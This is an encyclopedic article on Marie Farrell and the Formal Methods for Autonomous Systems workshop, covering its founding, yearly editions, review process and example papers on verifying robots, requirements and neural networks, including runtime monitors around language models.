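# Marie Farrell and the Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems (FMAS) workshop

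## Why the workshop was started, and its first meeting in 2019

Marie Farrell and Matt Luckcuck are computer scientists who study how to show that software, especially robot software, behaves as it should. In 2019, when both were researchers at the University of Liverpool (Farrell now works at the University of Manchester), they started Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems (FMAS), a yearly workshop with peer-reviewed papers. It covers the use of mathematics to state and check the behaviour of autonomous systems, which make and act on decisions without a human directing each one. The usual examples are driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and domestic robots, but a program that draws up a schedule unaided would also count.

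### Formal methods on a small example

A specification is a statement of required behaviour exact enough to settle whether any given run of a system complied. Suppose a hospital buys a cart to carry medicines along a corridor to a ward, and wants it to stop for people. "Stop for people" is too vague to be a specification, because it leaves open how near a person must be and how quickly the cart must halt. Formal methods are mathematically based techniques for writing specifications and for verifying, or showing, that a system or a model of it meets them.

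Temporal logic is a common language for the statements. It takes the "and", "or", "not" and "if" of ordinary logic and adds operators for order in time: □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually", ○ for "at the next step" and U for "until". Two requirements on the cart come out like this:

□ (person ahead → ○ stopped)

◇ at the ward

Whenever a person is ahead, the cart must be at a standstill one step later, and it must eventually reach the ward. The hospital needs both requirements because a cart that never leaves its charging point would meet the first.

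Model checking is one way to find out whether the requirements hold. If the corridor is divided into ten squares, the cart is on one of them, either moving or stopped, and a single person is on one of them or absent, which makes 10 × 2 × 11 = 220 possible states. These states, with rules for which can follow which, form a model of the cart. A model checker is a program that searches every state the model can reach and reports any path that breaks a stated property. Here it would soon report a path in which a person stands in the corridor for ever and the cart never arrives. The engineers must then give the cart a way round, or write down the assumption that people eventually move. The weakness of the technique is that the number of states grows quickly. A second person brings it to 2,420 and a third to 26,620, and real robots have far more than three things to keep track of.

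Runtime verification checks the cart itself while it runs. A monitor, usually a small separate program, reads the sensors and the wheel speed and compares them with the specification. If the wheels still turn one step after the sensors detect a person, the monitor can log the failure, alert a nurse or cut the motor. This catches things the model left out, such as the cart sliding on a freshly mopped floor. The difference between a model and the physical world is called the "reality gap", and much of the research at FMAS concerns it. However, a monitor gives no guarantee before the cart sets off, and Luckcuck (2021) notes in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that it takes up memory and processor time.

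### Three difficulties

Luckcuck and Farrell started the workshop because they wanted a venue for academic work on the verification problems specific to autonomous systems. They explained this in an article for the website of VALU3S, a research project both worked on after leaving Liverpool. The article describes three such problems: the system makes its own decisions, its surroundings change in ways nobody predicted, and in safety-critical settings a regulator has to accept the evidence.

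How hard the decisions are to check depends on how the engineers built the decision-maker. If the cart picks its route by explicit rules, a model checker can work through them, but a neural network has no rules to read, so it is much harder to verify. Luckcuck and Farrell conclude that designers should choose a checkable kind of autonomy from the start. Luckcuck compares the result to a driving licence. The skills required in a driving test could become a formal specification. Engineers could check a driverless car's decision-making against it before release, a monitor could keep checking afterwards, and the authorities could withdraw the "licence" of a car that stopped complying. Luckcuck concedes in passing that the comparison is awkward in situations where people expect a good driver to break a rule.

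In *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018) complain that modellers often ignore the environment or assume that it is fixed and known in advance. Others replace it with ready-made facts from the sensors. The cart example above does this too. It treats "person ahead" as either true or false, so the proof doesn't cover whether the camera can tell a person from a coat stand. A more faithful model narrows the reality gap but tends to be too large to check.

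Regulators matter because industries such as aerospace and nuclear power require certification before a safety-critical machine goes into service. Domestic robots face weaker rules but still need public trust. According to Luckcuck and Farrell, regulators have to understand what autonomy can and cannot do and what the output of a formal verification tool means. Aerospace already had a standard for using formal methods, but the UK's civil nuclear sector had only begun to discuss their use, with a white paper by academics and the regulator.

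As a remedy, the 2018 paper proposed integrated formal methods, which combine several methods, formal or not, on one system. In one of its examples, a driverless car joins and leaves a platoon of vehicles, and researchers used one model checker for the car's decisions and another for the timing. Farrell and colleagues claimed that only integrated methods would suffice for robots. Their evidence was a handful of one-off combinations, and they acknowledged that no general framework for robotics existed, so the claim is better read as a direction for research than as a result.

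### The survey

Both papers draw on a systematic survey of the field. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), Luckcuck and Farrell, with Louise Dennis, Clare Dixon and Michael Fisher, all then at Liverpool, asked what makes robots hard to specify and verify, which methods researchers use, and where those methods fall short. *ACM Computing Surveys* published the final version in 2019. On 21 May 2018 the team searched Google Scholar for work on the formal modelling, specification and verification of robotic systems, covering the first five pages of results and only papers from 2007 onwards. Of the 156 papers they looked at, 63 were in scope. They also followed up related work for the discussion, but based their counts on the 63.

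Model checking was by far the most common method in the survey, with 32 uses, against three of runtime monitoring and three of theorem proving, in which a person builds a step-by-step mathematical proof with a program's help. Eight papers combined methods. Thirty-three papers modelled the robot as states and transitions, like the model of the cart, and 27 stated the required properties in a temporal logic. Luckcuck and colleagues suspect that model checking is popular because it is automatic and because "we checked every state" is easy to explain to people without the mathematics. Their counts cannot confirm this, and although the counts show which methods researchers tried, they are little evidence of which caught the most faults. Model checking can also take a lot of memory. One team in the survey needed about ten gigabytes to check each safety property of a domestic robot.

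The survey divides the difficulties into those external to the robot and those that stem from its design. The external ones are modelling the environment and producing evidence for regulators and the public. The internal ones arise with software agents that make decisions, groups of robots, and robots that reconfigure themselves when something breaks. In a swarm, for example, a property that holds for *n* robots may fail for *n* + 1. In one study, a robot kept the whole swarm from moving on when only its wheels had failed, which would not have happened if it had failed completely.

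Luckcuck and colleagues argue that testing a robot is not enough, because each test, real or simulated, examines only part of what the system can do. No number of successful tests can therefore support a claim about all its behaviour. Field tests are also slow, and they can injure people or wreck the hardware. In *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) stress the early stages of development, when a field test of the control software may be impossible or dangerous.

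One result in the survey supports the use of simulation. Other researchers took 33 bugs that had appeared in a robot's field test and reproduced all but one in a crude simulation. But the experiment started from bugs that had already been found, so it leaves open how many both methods would miss. Formal verification has a similar limitation. A model checker searches the whole model, but the model includes a hazard such as a wet floor only if somebody thought to add it. The survey's position is therefore that testing and simulation are insufficient alone and should be used alongside formal methods.

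The survey acknowledges several obstacles. Engineers tend to see formal methods as an extra step that prolongs development and adds nothing to the product. Tools often cannot read each other's models. Few of the papers connected the checked model to the program that runs, a step the survey calls the "last link". A proof about 220 states is of little use if a programmer then copies the stopping rule into the cart incorrectly.

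### Porto, 11 October 2019

By their own account, Luckcuck and Farrell founded FMAS ("In 2019, we founded the workshop"). A news item from their project VALU3S, *The Third Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, also calls it "their workshop". FMAS's *Call for Papers* (2019) lists Farrell, Fisher and Luckcuck, all at Liverpool, as chairs. So Fisher helped to run the first meeting, though neither of the later accounts calls him a founder.

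The chairs planned a one-day workshop alongside Formal Methods 2019, a large conference in Porto. Their aims were to present recent work, discuss key difficulties and "stimulate collaboration between the robotics and formal methods communities" (Luckcuck, 2019, *Third CfP*). They asked for case studies and experience reports as well as new techniques, and particularly welcomed work on integrated formal methods, which the three of them had argued for the year before. Papers had a limit of either six or fifteen pages, and each was to have at least three reviewers.

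The online FMAS (2019) programme opens with a talk by Claudio Menghi of the University of Luxembourg on two years of work with companies. Menghi started from the premise that industry was still slow to adopt formal methods for autonomous systems. Part of the talk covered a catalogue of patterns for robot missions, made with PAL Robotics and Bosch. It gives developers a ready logical formula for each kind of task they repeatedly have to specify. The other part covered a way to turn written requirements into automatic checks of whether a test has passed, which Menghi's team had tried on a model of a real satellite.

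Kristin Rozier of Iowa State University spoke in the afternoon about monitors for aircraft and spacecraft. Rozier said that few runtime verification tools can work within a real craft's limits on space, timing, power, weight and cost. Even a tool that meets these limits must still pass flight certification. Rozier also reported successes on unmanned aircraft and on NASA's humanoid robot Robonaut2. Together, the two speakers discussed much the same obstacles as the survey, with examples from specific companies and hardware.

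FMAS (2019) accepted five papers, four long and one short:

- Keith Clark, Brijesh Dongol and Peter Robinson used temporal logic to state and prove properties of robot programs made of ordered "if this, do that" rules.
- Maike Schwammberger and Christopher Bischopink extended a controller for cars at intersections so that every car gets its turn within a bounded time, and checked it with the model checker UPPAAL Stratego.
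- Andreas Nonnengart, Matthias Klusch and Christian Mueller presented CriSGen, which takes a harmless traffic scene and computes close variants in which the self-driving car's planned manoeuvre would endanger a pedestrian.
- Louis Viard, Laurent Ciarletta and Pierre-Etienne Moreau described a partly built set of tools for defining and verifying the missions of unmanned aircraft.
- Gleifer Alves, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher built rules from the UK's Highway Code into the software agent that makes a car's decisions.

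Springer published the papers in 2020 in a *Lecture Notes in Computer Science* volume shared by several of the conference's workshops. The volume's entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *FM Workshops 2019*, lists Farrell and Luckcuck among the editors, but not Fisher. FMAS papers have appeared in the open-access series EPTCS since the workshop's second edition.

### A car at a junction

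The Highway Code paper shows how a sentence written for human drivers becomes something that a computer can check. Alves, Dennis and Fisher, in *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, took the Code's 14 rules on junctions and worked through rule 170, which tells drivers to watch out for other road users and not to cross or join a road until there is a safe gap. In slightly simplified notation, their version reads:

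□ (watch(AV, JC, RU) U (¬cross(RU, JC) ∧ exists(SG, JC))) → ◇ enter(AV, JC)

AV stands for the autonomous vehicle, JC for the junction, RU for any road user and SG for a safe gap. The vehicle watches for road users at the junction until nobody is crossing and there is a safe gap, and then at some point it enters.

Alves and colleagues next turned the formula into an agent, here a program made of beliefs (stored facts about the surroundings), goals and plans. Each plan names the beliefs that must hold before the agent acts. For the goal of entering the junction there are five:

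1. If there is something to watch for, watch for road users.
2. If at the junction, check whether anyone is crossing.
3. If someone is crossing, wait, give way and check again.
4. If nobody is crossing, check for a safe gap.
5. If nobody is crossing and there is a safe gap, enter.

This approach appeals to regulators because they can identify the beliefs that made the car pull out, which is not possible with a neural network trained on driving data.

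Read strictly, though, the formula specifies when the car gets to go but doesn't rule out going too early. The paper states that prohibition as a separate property, in plain English, that the agent does not enter whenever a road user is crossing or there is no safe gap. Alves and colleagues wanted to check this property against all the junction rules together, which would also expose conflicts between the rules, but they left the checking to later work. The paper's title changed accordingly. In the call for participation, FMAS's *Workshop* (2019), it began with "A Model Checking Agent-Based Architecture", but the published title does not include "model checking".

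The team found that Rules 175 and 176 of the Highway Code, which both deal with traffic lights, overlap. A person hardly notices this, but the team proposed a merged rule for a digital version of the Code. They also replaced a range of vague phrases, including instructions to take extra care, with "safe gap", which is either true or false. Some other part of the car has to decide how many metres make a gap safe. Luckcuck later cautioned that verifying an agent's decisions assumes that its sensors are right, and that caution applies here.

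*A Double-Level Model Checking Approach* (2021) carried out the promised verification for three junction rules, applying one model checker to the design and another to the agent program. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) moved the rules into a separate advisor that marks each action as compulsory or recommended, a distinction the formula for rule 170 could not express. Outside bodies can check that a car with the advisor obeys the rules without seeing the manufacturer's code. The Code's vague wording has been harder to deal with. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) starts from the same junction rules, written in a restricted English that a computer can execute. It uses these rules because most of the others describe how a good driver behaves and contain no explicit command or prohibition to translate.

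## How the workshop has run since 2020, and what Farrell does in it

FMAS grew out of conversations between Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher during a research project on robotics and AI in the UK nuclear industry. At the Porto meeting they did not know whether there would be another, as Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues recalled in *Proceedings Fifth International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023). The workshop then met every year up to 2025, and the organisers scheduled an eighth edition for November 2026.

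| Year | Place and dates | Host conference | Proceedings | Editors | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Porto, 11 October | FM | Springer volume shared with other workshops | Farrell, Luckcuck and others | not stated | 5 |
| 2020 | Online, 7 December | none | EPTCS 329 | Luckcuck, Farrell | 6 | 5 |
| 2021 | Online, 21–22 October | none | EPTCS 348 | Farrell, Luckcuck | 18 | 12 |
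| 2022 | Berlin, 26–27 September | SEFM | EPTCS 371, shared with ASYDE | Luckcuck, Farrell | 20 | not stated |
| 2023 | Leiden, 15–16 November | iFM | EPTCS 395 | Farrell, Luckcuck, Gleirscher, Schwammberger | 25 | 15 |
| 2024 | Manchester, 11–13 November | iFM | EPTCS 411 | Luckcuck, Xu | 19 | 14 |
| 2025 | Paris, 17–19 November | iFM | EPTCS 436 | Luckcuck, Schwammberger, Xu | 16 | 10 |
| 2026 | Southampton, 17–18 November (planned) | ICFEM | EPTCS (planned) | – | – | – |

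The hosts are all conferences on formal methods: Formal Methods (FM), Software Engineering and Formal Methods (SEFM), integrated Formal Methods (iFM) and the International Conference on Formal Engineering Methods (ICFEM). A co-located workshop shares the larger event's venue and registration. In 2022 FMAS also shared its meeting and proceedings with ASYDE, a workshop on automated software development. Luckcuck and Farrell (2022) edited the papers from both workshops in *Proceedings Fourth International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems (FMAS)*.

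The figure of 20 submissions for 2022 comes from the 2023 preface, which reports 25 submissions, five more than the year before. For the 2019 workshop in Porto, there is only an upper limit of 11. Farrell and Luckcuck (2021), in *Proceedings Third Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe their 18 submissions as more than the first two workshops had received together, and the 2020 workshop received six.

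Since the workshop moved to EPTCS after Porto, each volume has appeared within about a week of the meeting, so the papers have reached readers sooner.

The organisers moved the 2026 workshop to ICFEM after three years at iFM. ICFEM's *The 27th International Conference on Formal Engineering Methods* offers registration for FMAS alone or for both events. The FMAS home page lists 17 August as the paper deadline and 6 October as the decision date.

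### Two years online, and what remained of them

The second workshop was held online because of COVID-19, and separately from any conference. According to FMAS at the time, this was because many of the conferences that might have hosted it had stopped accepting workshops. It received only six papers. In *Proceedings Second Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck and Farrell (2020) thanked the reviewers for detailed work in a stressful year.

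The 2021 meeting was also online, but much larger. Registration was free, and 168 people signed up. According to VALU3S, about 40 to 60 of them attended each session, and a small local audience joined the organisers at Maynooth, the Irish university where Farrell and Luckcuck then worked. The session figure is the better measure of the audience, since people can sign up for a free event and not attend, and it is still respectable for a programme of twelve papers and two invited talks.

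When FMAS returned to a physical venue in Berlin, it kept a virtual option because, according to its announcement, the two online meetings had been well received. Every edition since has allowed remote presentation and attendance. Luckcuck and Xu (2024) admit in *Proceedings Sixth International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that this is often challenging to organise, but they want people who cannot travel to be able to take part. The prefaces for 2023 to 2025 mention remote participants but don't give their number, so it is hard to tell how many people benefit.

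Attending and presenting online are both free. However, at least one author of each paper must pay for on-site registration, even if nobody from the team travels, because FMAS has to cover the cost of running alongside a larger conference.

In 2025 FMAS offered to waive the registration fee for a limited number of students, with money from Formal Methods Europe, an association that promotes the field. Free student places in 2024 covered the workshop but not the host conference. The prefaces for 2023 to 2025 also include thanks to the association for student travel grants, but not the amounts or the number of students.

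### How a paper gets in

Authors usually submit in late summer and hear back a few weeks later. For the 2025 meeting, papers were due on 28 August, the committee sent its decisions on 6 October, and authors had until 17 October to revise. At least three people review each submission; in 2020, when there were only six, each received four reviews. The calls for 2021 to 2023 specify single-blind reviewing, in which reviewers know who wrote a paper but authors do not know who reviewed it.

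Most of the reviewers come from the programme committee, a group of volunteer researchers that had 21 listed members in 2020 and 40 in 2025. Sixteen papers with three reviews each make 48 reviews, so the average member in 2025 had little more than one to write.

In its early years the workshop distinguished only between long and short papers. Since 2022 authors have had to choose one of four categories:

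- A vision paper (six pages) describes a direction for future research.
- A research preview (six pages) presents a well-defined idea at an early stage. The organisers particularly welcome these from PhD students.
- An experience report (15 pages) tells what happened when somebody applied formal methods to an autonomous system, with the lessons.
- A regular paper (15 pages) covers finished work, such as a new technique, a completed application or an evaluation of existing techniques.

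FMAS asks authors to declare what kind of paper they are submitting so that reviewers can compare papers more fairly and judge a preview by suitable standards. Without these categories, a reviewer might reject a paper as underdeveloped because a PhD student has a promising method but no results yet, while another team has a finished case study.

The acceptance figures are compatible with this having worked. In 2021, under the old system, the committee accepted eight of nine long papers but only four of nine short ones. It accepted eight of 14 long papers and seven of 11 short ones in 2023, and 11 of 14 long papers and three of five short ones in 2024. Short papers thus fared much worse than long ones before the change, slightly better in 2023 and somewhat worse in 2024. But the numbers are so small that a couple of weak submissions in 2021 could account for the whole difference.

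### Fewer submissions since 2023

FMAS received a record 25 submissions in 2023, after three years of growth. Farrell and colleagues took the record as a sign that the workshop had become a reputable place to publish. Submissions then fell to 19 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

Luckcuck, Schwammberger and Xu (2025), in *Proceedings Seventh International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, acknowledge the decline but point, with some justification, to the range of countries. The 16 submissions came from institutions in 12 countries, including China and Japan, while the 25 submissions of 2023 came from 11. Some authors were new to the workshop and others had published there before. The committee accepted ten papers: seven regular papers, two research previews and one vision paper.

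Despite the shortfall, FMAS accepted only 63% of submissions in 2025, close to the 60% of 2023 and below the 74% of 2024. Over the five editions with figures for both submissions and acceptances, it accepted 56 of 84 papers, exactly two thirds. The workshop is therefore fairly easy to get into, as one would expect when it invites unfinished work.

The editors do not explain why submissions fell. In 2024, some authors may have sent their papers to the workshop's own journal issue, which was open to new work and closed in June, two months before the workshop's first deadline. That would not explain the further fall in 2025.

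### The journal issue

Workshop papers are short, and authors often expand them later for a journal. In its April 2023 call for papers, FMAS said it was applying for a special issue of *Science of Computer Programming*. The application succeeded, and the issue, *Advances in Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, marked the workshop's first five years. It was open to extended versions of papers from those years and to work that had not appeared at the workshop. It covered specification, verification and synthesis (generating a controller automatically from a specification instead of checking one that somebody has written).

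FMAS lists four guest editors: Luckcuck, Farrell, Maike Schwammberger of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Mario Gleirscher of the University of Bremen. Guest editors run a single themed issue under the journal's permanent editors. Luckcuck and Xu call the project the team's first step into journal editing. Submissions closed on 7 June 2024, and the first papers were online by November. The organisers have since announced further special issues for papers from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 workshops.

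### Farrell's roles, year by year

Farrell and Luckcuck organised FMAS almost entirely by themselves and "in equal partnership" for its first four years, according to the 2023 preface, which they both signed. The proceedings are consistent with this account, since the two edited the 2020, 2021 and 2022 volumes together and the order of their names alternated each year. Fisher, who had chaired the first meeting with them, also signed the 2020 preface but did not edit that volume.

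By 2023 the pair had concluded that the growing workshop was too much work for two people. Schwammberger and Gleirscher joined them as organisers, and all four edited that year's proceedings. In 2024 Luckcuck became general chair, and Mengwei Xu of Newcastle University, one of four new organisers, chaired the programme committee. Farrell stayed on both the organising and programme committees, but no longer held a chair or edited the proceedings. The arrangement was much the same in 2025, except that Schwammberger joined Xu in chairing the programme committee. The two edited that year's volume with Luckcuck. For 2026 FMAS lists Farrell as one of ten organisers, again without a chair.

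As Farrell's role in running FMAS became smaller, Farrell took on work for iFM, the conference that hosted it. In 2024 iFM met at the University of Manchester, where Farrell works, and Luckcuck and Xu name Farrell first among its four organisers. Farrell also organised iFM in Paris in 2025, with Caterina Urban and Ferruccio Damiani, according to that year's preface. Farrell was still an organiser of FMAS in both years. Each year the two events shared an invited talk and a session of papers, but it is unclear from the prefaces who arranged them. A separate meeting in Leiden in 2024 grew out of FMAS and a related workshop called AREA, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026).

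Farrell also co-wrote one of the five papers accepted in 2020 and two of the ten accepted in 2025. Organisers of small workshops commonly submit papers to them. Neither preface explains who handled the organisers' own papers, which would be especially useful to know for 2020, when Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher co-wrote a paper.

Farrell is credited, always alongside others, with editing four EPTCS volumes and the Porto proceedings, guest-editing the journal issue, organising iFM and writing the three papers. It is harder to tell who made the decisions that shaped the series, because the prefaces attribute the four categories, the remote option and the selection of papers to the organisers or the committee together. For the years up to 2022, when there were in effect two organisers, it is reasonable to give Farrell about half the credit for how the workshop ran, including the move online, the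 return to a physical venue and the introduction of the four categories. The best paper award, which began in 2024, came from a committee of eight, and the prefaces don't connect it with Farrell in particular.

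## What the papers are about, shown through three examples

The 2026 call for papers, FMAS's *8th Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2026), still lists the difficulties that led Luckcuck and Farrell to start the workshop: changing surroundings, independent decisions and evidence for regulators. Recurring approaches include writing exact requirements and building monitors. Four of the ten papers in FMAS's 2025 programme use monitors in some form, and three deal with components that learned their behaviour from data. None of the ten is mainly about regulators, but several discuss what certification would require.

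### Safe-ROS, a guard for an inspection robot

Engineers often assemble robots from free software packages that exchange messages through the Robot Operating System (ROS). Many of these packages have never been formally verified. Those that locate the robot and plan its path also rely on probabilities, so they occasionally steer it somewhere unsafe. This is a serious obstacle to using robots at nuclear sites, where they could spare people from radiation.

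*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) leaves the packages as they are and adds a Safety System, which monitors for hazards and can override the subsystem that drives the robot on its rounds. The Safety System consists of "safety instrumented functions", a term from the nuclear and chemical industries for components that take a protective action when a stated condition arises. The prototype has only one, which implements the requirement that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

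The team wrote this function as an agent, similar to the 2019 Highway Code agent but with a single plan. A small program reads the laser scanner and, if the shortest distance is under 5 cm, gives the agent the belief "too close". The agent then sends a stop signal and adds the belief "stopped". Another program, the orchestrator, normally passes speed commands from the driving software to the wheels unchanged, but after a stop signal it replaces them with zero.

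To verify the agent, Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker that explores every possible run of the agent program itself, with artificial inputs in place of the sensor readings. Because the checker works on the real program, nobody can introduce an error by copying a verified model into code. The property they proved was:

□ (too close → ◇ stopped)

This is much weaker than the requirement, which says "immediately". The model checker has no operator for the next step, so the team used "eventually" instead. A robot that stopped a minute after hitting a wall would satisfy this version. Both terms are also beliefs of the agent, which believes it has stopped as soon as it sends the signal, even if the wheels are still turning. The team acknowledge that the timing is an approximation and that the guarantee covers the agent's decisions, not the whole robot.

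They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, to prove that a stop request to the orchestrator always results in zero speed and that commands otherwise go through unaltered. The "last link" between proof and program is still missing here, because the orchestrator on the robot is written in Python and the proof is about a Dafny version of its logic.

The team then sent the robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, to visit three inspection points and return, first in a simulated nuclear waste store and then among cones and barrels in a Manchester laboratory. In the simulation, the agent stopped the robot so often that the team had to adjust the path planner, and the agent still had to intervene several times afterwards. In the laboratory, they moved some obstacles away from their mapped positions and shifted others while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time.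 The team doesn't report the number of runs, so the tests show that the parts work together but not how often they might fail.

Sensor error is probably the most important thing the proof leaves out. If the scanner misses a pane of glass, the agent never forms the belief "too close", and the formula remains true while the robot drives into the glass. The proof also leaves out delayed messages and faulty motors. Stopping may itself be unsafe if the robot comes to rest beside a hazard. In the prototype, the two subsystems share a computer and a scanner, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues want separate hardware in a final version.

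They also concede that a simple hardware cut-off could do what the present agent does. The case for a verified agent therefore depends on harder tasks, such as guiding the robot back to a door, which they have yet to attempt. Safe-ROS already offers a regulator a documented path from a hazard analysis to a requirement, a formula and the code. The operator or regulator would also have to accept the verification tools before anyone used Safe-ROS on a UK nuclear site.

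### From English to logic with FRET

Benjumea and colleagues produced their formula with FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which translates a restricted form of English into temporal logic. A FRET sentence can have seven parts, in a fixed order: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are required. If the writer leaves out the timing, FRET uses "eventually".

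Engineers new to formal specification may still struggle to write such sentences from nothing. Researchers have therefore collected ready-made patterns, like those in the catalogue that Menghi described in Porto. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, asked whether the existing patterns for robots, 28 in all, were enough for space. They reviewed 30 sources, found 116 requirements in 14 of them, and wrote each one in FRET's English. Forty-one requirements fitted an existing pattern and another 52 fitted a variation on one, often a version that applies only in a certain mode of operation. Most of the remainder went into five new patterns:

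- **Phases:** each phase of a mission leads to an event that starts the next.
- **Transmit:** when the necessary connections are present, the system sends data until all of it has gone.
- **Reconnect:** after losing a connection, the system keeps trying to restore it.
- **Stay in perimeter:** the system remains inside a boundary during certain actions.
- **Keep-out zone:** the system avoids an area during certain actions.

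The evidence for these patterns is uneven. Eleven of the 18 requirements behind them concern phases, while "reconnect" and "keep-out zone" have one requirement each. The team set aside another candidate partly because it also occurred only once. However, the five experts Etumi and colleagues consulted, including people from NASA and the Japanese space agency JAXA, had come across both "reconnect" and "keep-out zone" elsewhere, for instance in satellite constellations and in lunar rovers that must avoid craters. Almost all of the experts said that patterns for dealing with faults and failures were missing.

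The keep-out zone also shows how easily a short formula can be misread. For Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station, the new pattern gives □ (moving → ¬in zone). Under the standard definition of □, which includes the present moment, this is looser than an older pattern, □ (moving → □ ¬in zone), though Etumi and colleagues call it stricter. The older formula bans the robot from the zone forever once it has moved, while the new one bans it only while it is moving. The difference may be small in practice, because a robot generally has to move to enter a zone.

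*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), a later study by members of the same group, applied FRET to a robot that helps people get dressed. It started with 146 requirements from a hazard analysis and ended with 117 distinct formal ones. It is probably an FMAS paper, because the workshop's publisher, EPTCS, carries it and it went online on 18 November 2026, the second day planned for that year's meeting.

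Requirement R103 shows the steps. In English, it says that when corrective action is necessary, the robot must take it "in a timely manner". In FRET's English, the team wrote:

Upon corrective_action_required Robot shall within 30 seconds satisfy corrective_action_applied

From this FRET generated a formula. With shorter names, and in the notation of the hospital cart, it reads:

□ ((¬required ∧ ○ required) → ○ ◇[0,30] applied) ∧ (required → ◇[0,30] applied)

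The symbol ◇[0,30] means "at some point within the next 30 seconds". The part before the last ∧ covers any moment when the need for correction arises, meaning that "required" is false now and true at the next step. The robot's 30 seconds start at that next step. The part after the last ∧ covers a need that exists from the beginning, when there is no earlier step to compare with.

The obvious ambiguity is "timely". Two engineers could agree on the English sentence while one meant five seconds and the other a minute. FRET's timing field shows that a time limit is needed but can't supply one, and Chakraborty and colleagues stress that people who know the domain should choose it. Thirty seconds might do for a twisted sleeve and be far too long for a trapped arm, yet the formula sets the same limit for both. Using "upon" is also a decision, because it starts the clock only when the need arises.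 A second problem that appears before the robot has dealt with the first therefore gets no deadline of its own.

Another requirement asked the robot to detect potential collisions with "a high level of accuracy". The team turned this into a probability of at least 0.9, which would allow the robot to miss one in ten. A safety engineer may well object to that figure, and can do so because the requirement now states it.

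The total fell from 146 to 117, mainly because different hazards often required the same behaviour. The team also had to split some requirements. One, which required the robot to track the user, give a warning at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop, became three. One of those three was identical to a requirement from a different stage of dressing. But two requirements can share a formula without meaning the same thing. In one such pair, the first was about listening for the user's voice during an audio message, and the second was about stopping the message when the user speaks.

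FRET can also check whether any system could satisfy a whole set of requirements. In this study, it found that under one requirement the robot had to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately, while under two others it had to use several means of communication first. The team proposed a correction and repeated the check but did not report the result.

### Neural networks and language models

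Formulas like these treat "potential collision" as either true or false. In many robots, a neural network determines which it is. Authors at the workshop have tried both to prove properties of these networks and to guard against their errors.

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempted proof about the team's software, which looks for four kinds of fault in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn it in space. Two small neural networks, each with ten hidden neurons, recognise two of the faults and rate their urgency from 1 to 3. In ordinary tests, the software detected every case of these two faults but sometimes got the urgency wrong.

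The team wanted to know whether slight disturbances in the measurements would change a network's classification. They used Marabou, a verification tool that takes a range for each input of a network and either proves that all inputs within those ranges receive the same classification or finds one that does not. These networks are small enough that Marabou always gets one of these two results. In one case, noise of only 0.5% of the signal's size was enough to raise a fault's classification from urgency 1 to urgency 2. Scaling the whole signal by more than 2% changed many classifications. The networks did better on the more important question of whether there was a fault at all, although strong noise of one type could make them miss faults.

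However, the proofs cover only the networks. A Python program first converts the raw measurements into histograms, and the team knew of no tool that could analyse that program. Instead, they disturbed each recording ten times, ran the program on the results, and drew an envelope around the ten histograms for Marabou to check. When they tried a hundred disturbances, the envelope grew by only about 2%. Still, real noise could produce a histogram outside the envelope, so a pass does not guarantee how the network will behave on the satellite. Some histograms inside the envelope may also be impossible, so a failure may not reveal a real weakness. Longuet and colleagues say that the software's designers had not planned for formal verification, which supports Luckcuck and Farrell's advice to choose a checkable design from the start.

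Large language models are much larger than these networks. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, considers their reasoning too opaque to verify in advance and proposes putting a monitor around them to check their output. The monitor could, for example, stop an unsafe instruction before a robot carried it out. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason for the same approach in military staff work. The armed forces buy their models from vendors, who update them on their own schedule, so the part engineers can control is the interface between the model and other systems.

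More unusually, Ferrando suggests that language models should help the monitors. They could draft formal specifications from English and predict likely events so that a monitor can react sooner. In Ferrando's example, when a pedestrian is near a crossing, a model trained on driving logs predicts that the car will probably brake, and the monitor uses this prediction to estimate the danger earlier. Monitors would still be built and enforced formally. If the predictions proved unreliable, the monitor would discard them and go back to judging events as they happened.

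The paper proposes a research direction and reports no experiment of its own. The fallback is also more convincing for predictions than for specifications, because a monitor that works perfectly would still enforce the wrong rule if the requirement was mistranslated. A language model could easily translate "timely" as 30 seconds or as 60, and both would look equally formal. Ferrando says that nobody should take such drafts at face value, but a formal check cannot determine which number the hospital needs.

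Ferrando also mentions that language models could search for proofs. A proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a machine-written proof that passes is as good as a person's. If proofs became easy to produce, it would be more realistic to verify the ROS packages that Safe-ROS leaves unverified. The proofs would still not show that 5 cm is the right distance or that the scanner can detect glass.

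According to FMAS's *2024 Discussion*, participants in Manchester talked about the use of AI in formal methods, the physical world and the field's effects on society. In Paris the following year, participants discussed human-computer interaction, uncertainty and scalability as "grand challenges". They also considered how AI and language models affect their research, their conferences and scientific publishing, according to FMAS's *2025 Discussion*.

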